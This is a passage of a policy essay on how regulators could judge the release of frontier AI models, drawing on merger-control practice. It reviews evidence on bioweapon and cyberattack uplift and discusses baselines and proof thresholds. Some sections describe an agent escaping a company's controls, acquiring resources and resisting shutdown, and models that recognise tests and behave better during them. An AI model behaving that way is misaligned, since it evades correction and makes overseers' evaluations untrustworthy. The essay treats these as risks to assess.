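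A regulator bound by this requirement can't stop a model over a danger that nobody has thought to test for. Even careful experts leave out possible risks when they insist on evidence. Tse and colleagues don't analyse how publishing a model's weights affects loss of control, because they found no substantial evidence that publication increases that risk. They may be right, but the evidence may be lacking because nobody has run a suitable test.

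Lawmakers could make one exception to the theory-of-harm requirement. If a model did far better than any earlier one across a wide range of tests, the regulator could hold it back for 30 days while it looked for a theory of harm. It could do this only once for each model, so the exception couldn't turn into a ban. Some dangers would take longer than a month to find, and a government could guard against them only by restricting models for much longer without being able to say what harm it feared.

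## Whether paths to AI catastrophe can be specified and tested

How often a government would face that choice depends on how many paths to catastrophe people can describe in advance and test. People who want a strict theory-of-harm requirement think regulators can do this for the dangers that matter, which people who want developers to prove safety doubt. The adapted version of the requirement helps only with dangers that someone can describe before an inquiry runs out of time.

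*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes two ways to deal with an unknown future in a threat model. The modeler can assess how plausible certain claims about the future are, or assume they are true and work out what would follow.

Bales assumes that AI will become far more capable and widespread, that no single actor will dominate the world, that change will be slow enough for people to follow, and that AI agents won't pursue their goals without limit. A *polycrisis* is a set of harms that make one another worse. For example, AI might increase unemployment and inequality, and the resulting unrest might weaken a government just when it had to deal with AI-assisted cyberattacks. Bales argues that a polycrisis like this could end in lasting dictatorship or a loss of human control.

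A threat model built on assumptions can show that one event would plausibly lead to another, but estimating the likelihood of the outcome also requires estimating the likelihood of the assumptions. Suppose the world Bales describes has a 30% chance of coming about, and a catastrophe has a 10% chance in that world. This path then adds only 3 percentage points to the overall risk. If analysts assess a threat model's claims about the future instead of assuming them, they can estimate an overall probability, but they need evidence for every claim. The FTC's case against Meta's acquisition of Within failed for lack of evidence for one claim, that Meta would otherwise have built its own fitness app.

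Bales compares his approach to NASA's planning for a space mission, in which engineers investigate any failure plausible enough to deserve attention. He doesn't try to show that a polycrisis is likely, and he deliberately leaves out good outcomes, such as AI helping cyber defenders more than attackers. That is a sensible way to decide what to investigate, but a regulator that banned a model on this basis would be ignoring the evidence for good outcomes.

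Engineers in older industries can usually list what might go wrong. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke reactor accidents down into smaller events, such as the failure of a safety system, and estimated the probability of each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that this method requires failures that can be specified and bounded in advance, and that those of a general-purpose model working in open-ended settings can't be. Researchers still describe most AI catastrophes in words and have few ways to estimate their probability. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers for "state of the art" risk modelling, but experts don't agree on what that is.

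### Biological weapons

A theory of harm about biological weapons is easy to state. Someone who wants to kill many people but has no training learns from a model how to make a dangerous virus, gets the materials, makes the virus and releases it. Recent experiments mostly test the middle of this chain, where the person has to act on the model's advice. Researchers call the ability that the model adds *uplift*, and measure it against what people can do with the internet alone.

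Models help novices a great deal with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people with little biology experience eight sets of difficult problems. Those with access to leading models from mid-2025 were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had an expert comparison, though the experts had no models and at most half an hour per question. But the study was small. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without models, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience typically did one task each.

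The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so a more skilled user might gain more.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) reports a less alarming result for written attack plans. In the study, 527 non-experts planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with or without an unreleased model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. An improvement counted only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale. Only the plans for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material, met both criteria, and the plans for biological weapons improved the least.

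Amazon then added safeguards aimed at the radiological problem and found in new tests that the model no longer passed the threshold. That is roughly how a specific theory of harm should lead to a narrow remedy. But nobody could carry out the plans, so the grades are expert opinions about what would have happened.

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, came closer to real conditions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models without the usual safety filters, as well as the internet. The rest had only the internet. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. Experts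 and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of about 27% and 12%.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with models than without them reached the step. Pooling the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

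The same analysis gave an 86% probability that models helped at all. Most scientists would say the trial's main result showed no significant difference. A court deciding what was more likely than not might still accept that the models helped a little, though it could hardly find that they helped a lot. A developer that had to prove its model gave no substantial help would find that just as hard with these figures.

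The novices may also have done badly partly because the models gave them bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, re-examined the trial using participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task began with choosing which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them, which people can do at a desk. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right pieces, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.

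That is a 41% success rate among the people who started the hands-on work correctly, so their lack of laboratory experience may have held them back less than it first appeared. These 29 people may also have been more able than the others, in which case the others would have succeeded less often even with better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, and they expect that new trials could find more uplift.

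Biologists disagree about how much a lack of laboratory practice protects against misuse. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, finds that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. SecureBio's Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) counter in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

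Standard sets of test questions, or *benchmarks*, won't settle this. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, although models have recently improved most on difficult tasks that may matter more for real risks.

A regulator would therefore need new laboratory trials, which are slow. In an account published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), one of the Active Site researchers writes that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. The researcher suggests running such trials perhaps twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. This schedule works only if a developer can still tighten its safeguards after release.

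The trial also did not test several links in the theory of harm. Active Site gave the novices a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial can't show whether an attacker could set one up. It also can't show whether anyone who wants to kill many people would choose this method. A regulator would have to rely on police intelligence and the history of earlier attempts to assess those links.

### Cyberattacks

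There is much more evidence about cyberattacks, because criminals attack companies every day and researchers can safely let a model attack a simulated network, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites real attacks in 2025 in which AI meaningfully helped the attackers. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents could also break into a real company's systems.

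Murray and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation SaferAI, try to turn such evidence into an estimate of yearly damage for nine kinds of attack. They multiply four numbers:

yearly damage = attacking groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

One of the nine is *ransomware*, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. In this version they also steal data from small companies and threaten to publish it. Without AI, Murray and colleagues estimate that about 10 fairly skilled groups carry out such attacks. Each makes around 200 attempts a year, of which roughly 10% succeed:

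10 × 200 × 10% = 200 successful attacks a year

The chance of success is itself a product of 11 probabilities, one for each stage of the attack, from finding a vulnerable company to disabling its files. If each stage is 81% likely to succeed once the earlier ones have, the whole attack succeeds about 10% of the time. If AI raised each stage to 90%, the attack would succeed about 31% of the time, and the same 10 groups would carry out over 600 successful attacks a year instead of 200. A modest improvement at every stage, or a modest error in estimating each one, can therefore greatly change the estimated number of successful attacks.

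Murray and colleagues had to use judgement even for the figures without AI. They thought there might be as few as one such group or as many as 40. They estimated each group's attempts per year in three ways, which gave 150, 350 and 400. They settled on 200 because they put most weight on how many attacks ten people could manage, and gave a range of 75 to 500. Together, the two ranges imply a total of between 75 and 20,000 attempts a year.

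Published statistics didn't help much, because attackers rarely talk about their failures and companies often don't disclose that they were hacked. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. Murray and colleagues estimate that this would mean about 160,000 attempts per criminal, so the figure probably includes every suspicious email.

Estimates of AI's effect depend even more on judgement. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how each number would change if a model could solve particular benchmark tasks. Because this took so much time, they did it only for the ransomware example and used AI-simulated experts for the other eight. When both groups estimated the ransomware risk, the human experts predicted much larger increases than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large. SaferAI's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI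 Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the field as in its infancy, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

The calculation is still useful to a regulator because it shows where people disagree. A developer could accept that there are 10 groups but dispute the claim that its model would raise their success rate, in the same way that the CMA and Microsoft argued over Call of Duty.

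A bigger weakness here is that the best data concern ordinary crime. Hundreds of attacks on small companies would do a lot of damage without being a catastrophe under California's law, which counts only single incidents. Only two of the nine scenarios involve critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and Murray and colleagues measure the harm in money instead of lives. According to the simulated experts' estimates, the AI of late 2025 couldn't help much with sophisticated attacks on large infrastructure, but a model able to solve every benchmark task probably could. Models have improved a lot since then, so those estimates need redoing before anyone relies on them.

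### Loss of control

In one possible theory of harm about loss of control, a company gives an AI agent access to its computers, and the agent starts pursuing an aim that its developers didn't intend. It gets past the company's controls, obtains money and computing power elsewhere, and resists attempts to stop it, until people can no longer take back control.

There is direct evidence for some of the early links. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and testers can measure some of the abilities an agent would need, such as stealth, which Google DeepMind examined in its safety case. The later links rest mostly on argument. The July incident ended far short of a catastrophe, so it can't show that agents could keep power once people tried to take it back.

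Bales notes that the usual argument for an AI takeover requires systems that seek power very strongly and are capable of seizing it. He mentions several reasons for doubt, including that people might avoid building such systems or use other AI tools to resist them. He thinks a takeover becomes more plausible in a society that a polycrisis has already weakened and where people have handed many important decisions to AI. But this scenario is harder to prove, because a regulator would also have to show that society would be in that condition.

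People could also lose control gradually, without any AI system rebelling. Companies and governments that let AI make their decisions might outcompete those that don't, until AI systems make most of the choices that shape society. These systems might pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as economic growth, at the expense of human wellbeing. No company or government could safely stop relying on AI on its own, because its competitors would continue to use it.

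A regulator that reviews one release at a time could hardly attribute this to a particular model. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) made a related criticism of Anthropic's first safety policy, which covered only disasters "directly caused" by an AI model. Several models could each be safe enough alone and still cause a catastrophe together.

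Jackson and colleagues observe that experts on catastrophic AI risk disagree about both how the scenarios fit together and the numbers in them. Experts can disagree about how many ransomware groups there are while agreeing that the number matters, but in the case of loss of control, they disagree about whether advanced AI would seek power at all. More data would help settle the first dispute, but it's much less clear what evidence would settle the second before such systems exist.

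### Models that may behave differently when tested

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. An AI model that has learned to tell tests from ordinary use might similarly behave better than usual during tests or hide an ability, without anyone having programmed it to. Even a model that doesn't recognise tests may behave differently in ordinary use because, as Kasirzadeh points out, real users' requests can differ a lot from testers' requests.

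Passing a test is much less reassuring if a dangerous model can recognise the test. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and a safe model always passes the test. If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of danger from 50% to about 9%. If the dangerous model often recognises the test and passes 80% of the time, a pass lowers the probability only to about 44%.

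In both versions, a model that fails is certainly dangerous. Tests that a model might recognise are therefore more useful to a regulator trying to prove danger than to a developer trying to prove safety. If the model passed, a strict theory-of-harm requirement would allow its release, although the regulator had learned very little. A safety-case requirement would keep the model off the market until the developer found better evidence of safety.

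The Commission prefers emails from before a deal because merging companies also behave well while an authority is watching. The closest equivalent for AI is a record of what a model did during ordinary work inside the company. The evaluators whom Amodei wants to place in AI companies could read such records. But a new model may have only a few weeks of them, and a model that suspects it is being watched could behave well during ordinary work too.

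### Abilities that appear after the theory is written

An AI model can become more dangerous after the regulator has finished its inquiry, because users can connect it to better tools, combine it with other models or give it more computing time. By contrast, two petrol stations that merge will probably still be selling petrol a year later. METR adds that outsiders may need months to develop better tools for a model, and that users also need time to learn what it can do. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture for help, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have been useful.

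New versions can also surprise their developers. GLM-5.3's cyber ability, for example, developed faster than Z.ai had expected. A finding about one model may therefore be of limited use for the next.

A regulator's theory of harm could identify an ability that the harm requires but today's models lack, such as giving reliable advice on choosing the right DNA, and the regulator could reopen the inquiry when a model gains that ability. It can't do this for a harm that nobody has thought of. The usual way to look for such harms is *red-teaming*, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous, and Kasirzadeh notes that its success depends on the testers' expertise and creativity.

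Jackson and colleagues describe a more systematic method. Assessors trace the harm that each of a model's abilities, knowledge and means of acting could lead to. They also work backwards from the parts of society that could suffer to the features of the model that might be responsible. This should find some dangers that familiar disaster stories leave out, but the assessors still have to recognise each connection. A regulator would have a better list of possible harms, but might not be able to prove any of them, because the method produces broad bands of risk instead of precise probabilities.

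### How the evidence compares with a merger file

A merger authority usually starts with sales records and internal documents. An AI regulator would have comparable evidence for some dangers and almost none for others.

| Subject | Past cases | Everyday records | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | Prices and customers' choices over many years | Emails and board papers | Seldom needed |
| Biological misuse | Few attacks, mostly without AI | Users' conversations with models | Trials with volunteers on safer tasks |
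| Cyberattack | Many attacks, often unreported | Police and insurance records, users' conversations | Attacks on simulated networks |
| Loss of control | Limited incidents | Logs of agents' work | Tests that the model may recognise |

Internal documents also prove something different in AI cases. A manager's email about why the company wants to buy a rival is evidence of what the company will do, because the company makes that decision. If an engineer writes that a model worries her, the email shows what she believes and may lead a regulator to the right test, but she doesn't decide how criminals will use the model or how it will behave.

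Past data are also a less reliable guide to AI risks than to the effects of mergers. Merger economists can assume that drivers will respond to petrol prices next year much as they did last year. The Active Site trial was the largest of its kind, but within about a year newer models no longer made some of the mistakes that contributed to its result.

### What a regulator could show today

A regulator could probably meet a theory-of-harm requirement for some cyberattacks. It could name the attackers, test whether a model helps them attack a realistic network, and use records of earlier attacks to estimate the damage. It would have the most trouble showing how a successful attack would lead to a catastrophe, because few attacks have come close to causing one.

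For biological weapons, a regulator could state every link in the path to a catastrophe, but some links would be poorly supported. If it had to show that an attack was more likely than not, it would almost certainly lose. If it only had to show that releasing a model more likely than not created a substantial risk, the case might depend on a new laboratory trial with current models. The existing evidence seems strong enough to justify ordering that trial, and perhaps withholding a model's weights until the results arrive.

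A regulator would have to divide loss of control into separate scenarios. It could state and test the claim that a particular agent, given access to a company's network, would break out and attack other companies. It could also describe an AI takeover step by step, but it couldn't prove the later steps to any ordinary legal standard. If people gradually handed decisions over to AI, the regulator would struggle even to say which release to stop. Lawmakers who take the dangers of takeover and gradual handover seriously would need rules that apply to all developers of advanced AI, whether or not anyone can show that a particular model would cause the harm.

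## What an AI release should be compared with

A regulator that can show how a model would help an attacker still has to decide what to compare the model's release with. The hacking model in the example release looks very dangerous compared with a world without AI, but less so compared with one where criminals can already download a model nearly as good. Merger authorities face the same choice in every case and have fairly detailed rules for it.

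### How merger authorities choose

The EU's 2004 merger guidelines mentioned the counterfactual only briefly, as Gleiss Lutz points out, but the European Commission's April 2026 draft has 15 paragraphs on it. The usual starting point is still the market before the deal, adjusted for predictable changes such as a new law or a competitor's planned expansion. If a war or health emergency has distorted the market, the Commission can use a more normal period instead. It will consider a different deal the companies might have made only in exceptional cases.

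Merging companies can't choose whichever future suits them as the comparison for their merger. The Commission disregards a decline that they would cause themselves. It also disregards a competitor's plan to enter the market if the plan would go ahead only after the merger.

The European Commission blocked a merger between Greece's two main airlines, Aegean and Olympic, in January 2011 but approved it in October 2013, because it had changed its view of the counterfactual, or what would happen without the merger. In 2011, it objected that the airlines together had over 90% of domestic air travel, and it did not accept that Olympic was about to fail. When the airlines tried again during Greece's long recession, the Commission agreed that Olympic would soon close anyway and that Aegean would pick up its passengers. Passengers would lose Olympic as a competitor with or without the merger, so the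 merger itself did them no harm.

### Marginal risk

The AI version of this comparison comes largely from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They were writing about models that anyone can download, and wanted to know how much risk these add to what society already faces. Their method has six steps, which they applied to fake sexual images of real people:

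1. Name the threat. Here, someone makes such images of a person they know or of a public figure.
2. Describe the risk without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had made over 100,000 such images of women with older techniques.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can take the images down, for example.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Open models make it much easier for people without technical skill to produce images of a particular person.
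5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Many image models run on a phone, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading, but platforms can remove versions built for this purpose.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk here. But they thought the added risk from automated searches for software flaws was low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. Z.ai has since published its list of over 2,000 flaws alongside GLM-5.3, so a finding of low marginal risk can go out of date quickly.

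The method allows several baselines, including older technology, closed models and a more restricted release of the same model. In the imagined hospital trial, 12 of 20 teams succeeded with the new model and four of 20 with the best public model. If only one team in 20 could succeed using the internet alone, the new model would add 11 successes over the internet but eight over the public model. Both figures are correct, but a developer would prefer the smaller one.

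Kapoor and colleagues didn't intend the method to settle whether to release a model. It leaves out the benefits of release and the downsides of withholding a model, and it can't assess risks nobody has thought of. They found that six of the seven earlier studies they examined skipped or only partly completed some of its steps.

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness as marginal risks. Tse and colleagues would decide how much testing an open model needs by comparing it with the best closed models. A more capable model would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while a much less capable one would need only a simpler evaluation. They add that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with such baselines.

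### Comparison clauses in the Code and company policies

The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice lets a developer skip some work, including independent external testing, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment or been on the market before the Code was published. The developer must show that the new model creates no materially different risk scenarios, scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and has no known differences that would make it riskier.

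Since the new model can't score higher than the reference model, this clause gives developers little room to raise the risk from one release to the next. But the benchmarks may miss a new danger, and older models can serve as references without ever having gone through the Code's assessment.

In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic included a similar clause in its 2025 policy, arguing that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It said it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

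The Code requires a developer to match a model that regulators have some reason to think is safe, whereas these company policies let the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective slows this decline but doesn't stop it, because a company can be slightly more careful than a reckless competitor and still be reckless.

Companies can also rewrite these clauses. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares earlier and later versions of developers' safety frameworks. In one earlier version, the developer said it would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophe, but the later version allows release once safeguards have reduced the risk to a moderate level. The frameworks also define risk levels differently, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so one company might withhold a model that another would release.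 A regulator that took its baseline from a company's policy would have to keep checking whether the company had changed it.

### How small increases add up

Suppose the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is 2%, and ten releases each add 1 percentage point, bringing it to 12%. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is about 18% at 2% a year and about 72% at 12% a year. Yet each release looks like a small change when compared only with the one before, and later releases seem to matter less than earlier ones. The first raises the yearly risk by half, from 2% to 3%, while the tenth raises it by about a tenth, from 11% to 12%.

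Successive releases add up to a larger risk only if each one gives attackers something new. If ten developers publish equally capable models, attackers gain most of the benefit from the first, and blocking the tenth would achieve very little. Comparing a release with existing models is therefore sound when the new model is a near-copy, but misleading when each model is a little more capable than the last.

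Comparing a release with what would happen without it also misleads when developers act at the same time. If two developers are about to publish equally dangerous models in the same week, each can truthfully say that withholding its own model would not reduce the risk, even though withholding both would.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let overall risk grow exponentially. The problem is worst for open models, because nobody can recall published weights. The paper recommends studies that compare what people can do with a model to what they can do without AI. It also recommends a margin of safety, such as setting the limit for an open model about halfway to the ability of a human expert. If a study's range of plausible results overlapped with the limit, the developer would have to run a larger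 study.

A *fixed baseline* of this kind stops risk from building up indefinitely across releases. If the limit were 5 points above the original 2%, the first five releases would pass and the sixth would fail. But criminals would already have the fifth model, so blocking the sixth would prevent only 1 point of risk, and its developer would be blocked because of risks that five others had created. Developers would also have a reason to rush their releases out before the limit was reached.

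Another remedy is a *cumulative limit*, a ceiling on the total risk from all releases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that each company define the maximum risk it will accept. That helps with a company's own series of models, but ten companies that each allowed themselves 2 points could still add 20 in total. Only a government, or several governments together, could set a ceiling for all of them. Tse and colleagues suggest a looser approach than a ceiling, with developers periodically reviewing whether the trend across releases should change the threshold for the next one. They also point out that whether a model is acceptable depends on how well society can withstand the harm. If hospitals repaired their networks, the total risk would fall, and developers could again release models without exceeding the ceiling.

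Merger authorities have dealt with a version of this problem by looking at total concentration as well as the increase. The American presumption based on concentration, for example, applies only if a merger raises concentration by enough and leaves the market highly concentrated. The same small increase can therefore trigger the presumption in a market with few firms but not in one with many.

Comparing each case with the situation left by earlier ones can be hard on whoever comes last. In 2011, two mergers between hard-drive makers reached the European Commission a day apart. The Commission compared the first to arrive, Seagate's purchase of Samsung's hard-drive business, with a market of five makers and approved it without conditions. It compared the second, Western Digital's purchase of Hitachi's business, with a market that had already lost Samsung as a competitor, and made Western Digital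 sell some of its production equipment. An AI regulator could similarly ask how much risk a release would add and how high the total would then be. It would need far better estimates of both than anyone has now, although broad bands of risk might be enough to show that the total was rising.

### When a rival would release it anyway

Developers often argue that if they hold a model back, a competitor at home or in China will soon release something just as capable. Sometimes they are clearly right. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June, Anthropic replied that GPT-5.5 had the same problem. Officials could test that claim because GPT-5.5 already existed. A prediction about an unreleased model is much weaker evidence.

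The closest claim in merger control is that one of the companies is failing, as in the Greek case. The merging companies have to prove it, and the Commission does not accept temporary money troubles as proof. If a parent company says that it will close a loss-making division, the Commission checks that this is more than a management decision to drop a weak business. A developer could face similar conditions and have to show that:

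- a rival will soon release a model about as capable, whatever the developer does;
- the rival's model will reach the same attackers, with safeguards that are no stronger;
- no less harmful option, such as giving defenders access first, would protect people in the meantime.

The first condition matters because releases influence one another. A rival may plan to publish only because it expects the developer to do so, and each company can then cite the other's plans to justify its own release. The Commission's rule about competitors whose plans depend on the merger would exclude evidence of such plans. Its rule about declines that the merging companies would cause themselves would exclude a developer's threat to move abroad and release the model from there.

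Useful evidence might include the rival's announced release date, test results for its finished model, and its record of publishing on time. The British tests that found leading public models four to seven months behind private ones support a general expectation that a comparable model will arrive, but they don't show that a particular company will publish it next month.

Merging companies that argue one of them would otherwise fail have to prove it, partly because they have that firm's accounts. The same reasoning doesn't fully apply to a developer's claim about what its competitors will do, because a developer usually knows little about their secret plans. A regulator that can demand documents from every developer in the country may know more, and it could reasonably be expected to check the claim against the information it has.

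The argument that a rival would release a similar model anyway is also weak when the rival is domestic, because the regulator can restrict that rival too. It is stronger when the rival is a foreign company that the regulator can't restrict. Even then, the regulator shouldn't assume that the foreign company will release everything at once, since Z.ai gave security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before it published the weights.

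An uncertain claim about a rival may still matter. The economic consultancy Oxera, in *European Commission Draft Merger Guidelines under EUMR 139/2004* (2026), objects that the Commission's draft guidelines require different degrees of certainty for different counterfactuals. Oxera wants the Commission to weigh futures by likelihood when several are realistic, instead of picking one.

Suppose a regulator is considering a six-month delay. There is a 60% chance that a rival will publish a comparable model after one month, and a 40% chance that none will appear within the six months. If the regulator assumes the likelier future, the delay protects people for one month. If it ignores the rival because its plans aren't certain enough, the delay seems to protect them for the full six. Weighing both gives three months:

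60% × 1 month + 40% × 6 months = 3 months

This approach seems best for AI because regulators will rarely be sure what competitors will do. It also keeps a developer from winning merely by showing that a rival's release is slightly more likely than not.

### The harm a model could prevent

The comparison can also favour release, because a model that causes some harm may prevent more. Yoo (2026) argues in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* that people should compare AI with real-world alternatives instead of with zero risk. Yoo quotes the Australian government's Productivity Commission, which would compare a self-driving car with a competent, licensed human driver, and a diagnostic AI tool with a health practitioner working without it, since nobody diagnoses perfectly.

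If human drivers kill 50 people a year in a city and self-driving cars would kill 20, a rule that demanded zero deaths would keep self-driving cars off the road, and 30 more people would die each year. Yoo adds that no amount of spending makes a system perfectly reliable. A model that is right 99.999% of the time still makes 10,000 mistakes in a billion answers, and a company that spent its whole budget on security would have no product and would still not be completely secure.

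Yoo writes mainly about standards for ordinary commercial uses, where the argument works well because people know roughly how often drivers crash and doctors misdiagnose. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often engineered pandemics would happen without AI. The real-world comparison is still the right one for catastrophic risk, but the regulator would have to estimate the risk both with and without AI. It would also have to ask, as in the example release, whether people could get the benefit without full publication.

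Even when two options save the same number of lives overall, people may not regard them as equal. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Out of 100 patients, 80 survive with either treatment. But the first kills nobody, while the second saves 40 people who would have died and kills 10 who would have lived. Richens and colleagues say that doctors prefer the first, and they propose a formula that subtracts an extra penalty for harm:

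value = expected benefit − (1 + λ) × expected harm

Here λ is how much extra weight the decision-maker gives to causing harm. If λ is zero, both treatments score 30 lives per 100 patients. If λ is 1, harm counts double and the second treatment scores only 20. A regulator could use the same reasoning to prefer a restricted release that saves 30 lives and causes no deaths to a full release that saves 40 lives and causes 10 deaths. People who think only the net number of lives saved matters would set λ at zero.

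The result also depends on what Richens and colleagues call the default action, meaning what the decision-maker would otherwise have done. To measure harm, they would compare a medicine with a placebo, and a negligent doctor's treatment with standard medical practice. An AI regulator could likewise compare a release with withholding the model or with what other developers normally do. If it chose normal practice, a developer that was as careless as its competitors would appear to do no harm.

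## What mistakes cost and how much proof to demand

A regulator will rarely be certain that a release would do harm, even after choosing what to compare it with. How sure the regulator should be before acting depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Let D be the cost of wrongly restricting a model that would have done no harm, and L the loss from wrongly allowing one that leads to a disaster. If the probability of the disaster is p, restricting the model has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D, and allowing it has an expected cost of p × L. Restricting is the cheaper choice when:

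p > D ÷ (D + L)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold for proof is 50%, the "more likely than not" rule that the Court of Justice confirmed in *CK Telecoms*. If a disaster would do far more harm than a delay, the threshold is much lower.

If delaying the example release for six months would cost $20 billion in lost benefits, and the attacks on hospitals would cost $1 trillion, the threshold is 20 ÷ 1,020, or about 2%. American regulators value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so $1 trillion is equivalent to about 75,000 deaths. The attacks would do that much damage only if they spread far beyond the single region in the regulator's theory.

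| Cost of wrongly restricting (D) | Cost of wrongly allowing (L) | Restrict if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $10 billion | 67% |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | 50% |
| $20 billion | $100 billion | 17% |
| $100 billion | $1 trillion | 9% |
| $20 billion | $1 trillion | 2% |
| $5 billion | $1 trillion | 0.5% |
| $20 billion | $10 trillion | 0.2% |

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged. L should include only the harm that the restriction would prevent. If a six-month delay would prevent half of the $1 trillion loss, L is $500 billion and the threshold rises to about 4%.

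A restriction can itself cause harm. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) gives the example of CFCs, chemicals that governments phased out to protect the ozone layer. Some of the substitutes proved toxic in animal tests, and their higher price slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. The regulator has to count such side effects whether or not its original fear was right. If the delay also left hospitals without a tool that would have prevented $10 billion in losses from ordinary attacks, D would rise to $30 billion, L would fall to $990 billion, and the threshold would be about 3%.

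The formula stops working if L is infinite. Some people regard human extinction as infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives. The threshold is then zero, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would justify stopping any model. But stopping the model might also have a one-in-a-trillion chance of letting a reckless competitor cause extinction, and the formula can't compare two infinite losses. Kaivanto therefore requires both losses to be finite, which also excludes the view that no danger could justify holding back innovation.

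A very large but finite loss does not cause this problem. Valuing each of the 8 billion people alive today at $13 million puts the loss from extinction at about $100 quadrillion. A delay that cost $20 billion would be worthwhile if it removed a one-in-five-million chance of extinction.

### What a delay costs

There is little direct evidence on what it costs to delay a single AI model. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI had been worth $97 billion to American consumers in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. At that rate, six months without any generative AI would have cost them about $49 billion. But people who can't get a new model keep using the old ones, so delaying one release costs them only the value of the improvement. The developer's lost sales aren't a good measure either, because its customers may pay a competitor instead.

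Delaying the whole technology would cost much more. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would add roughly 1% to American output over ten years, while Goldman Sachs had forecast a 7% gain in world output. If gains of those sizes built up evenly in a $30 trillion economy, setting all AI progress back by six months would cost $15 billion to $105 billion a year, or roughly $150 billion to $1 trillion over the decade. Both forecasts predate most of what AI can now do, so they may be too low.

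On these figures, delaying one important model could plausibly cost $20 billion. If a general pause cost $1 trillion and prevented a disaster of the same size, the regulator would need to be 50% sure instead of 2%. A pause might also prevent more disasters than a delay to one model, so the regulator could act with less certainty than 50%.

A dollar estimate may leave out the most important harm from delay, which is the deaths of people whom delayed medicines would have saved. At $13 million a life, $20 billion is equivalent to about 1,500 deaths. If the delayed medicines would have saved more people than that, the estimate of D would be too low.

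### Whether mistaken approvals correct themselves

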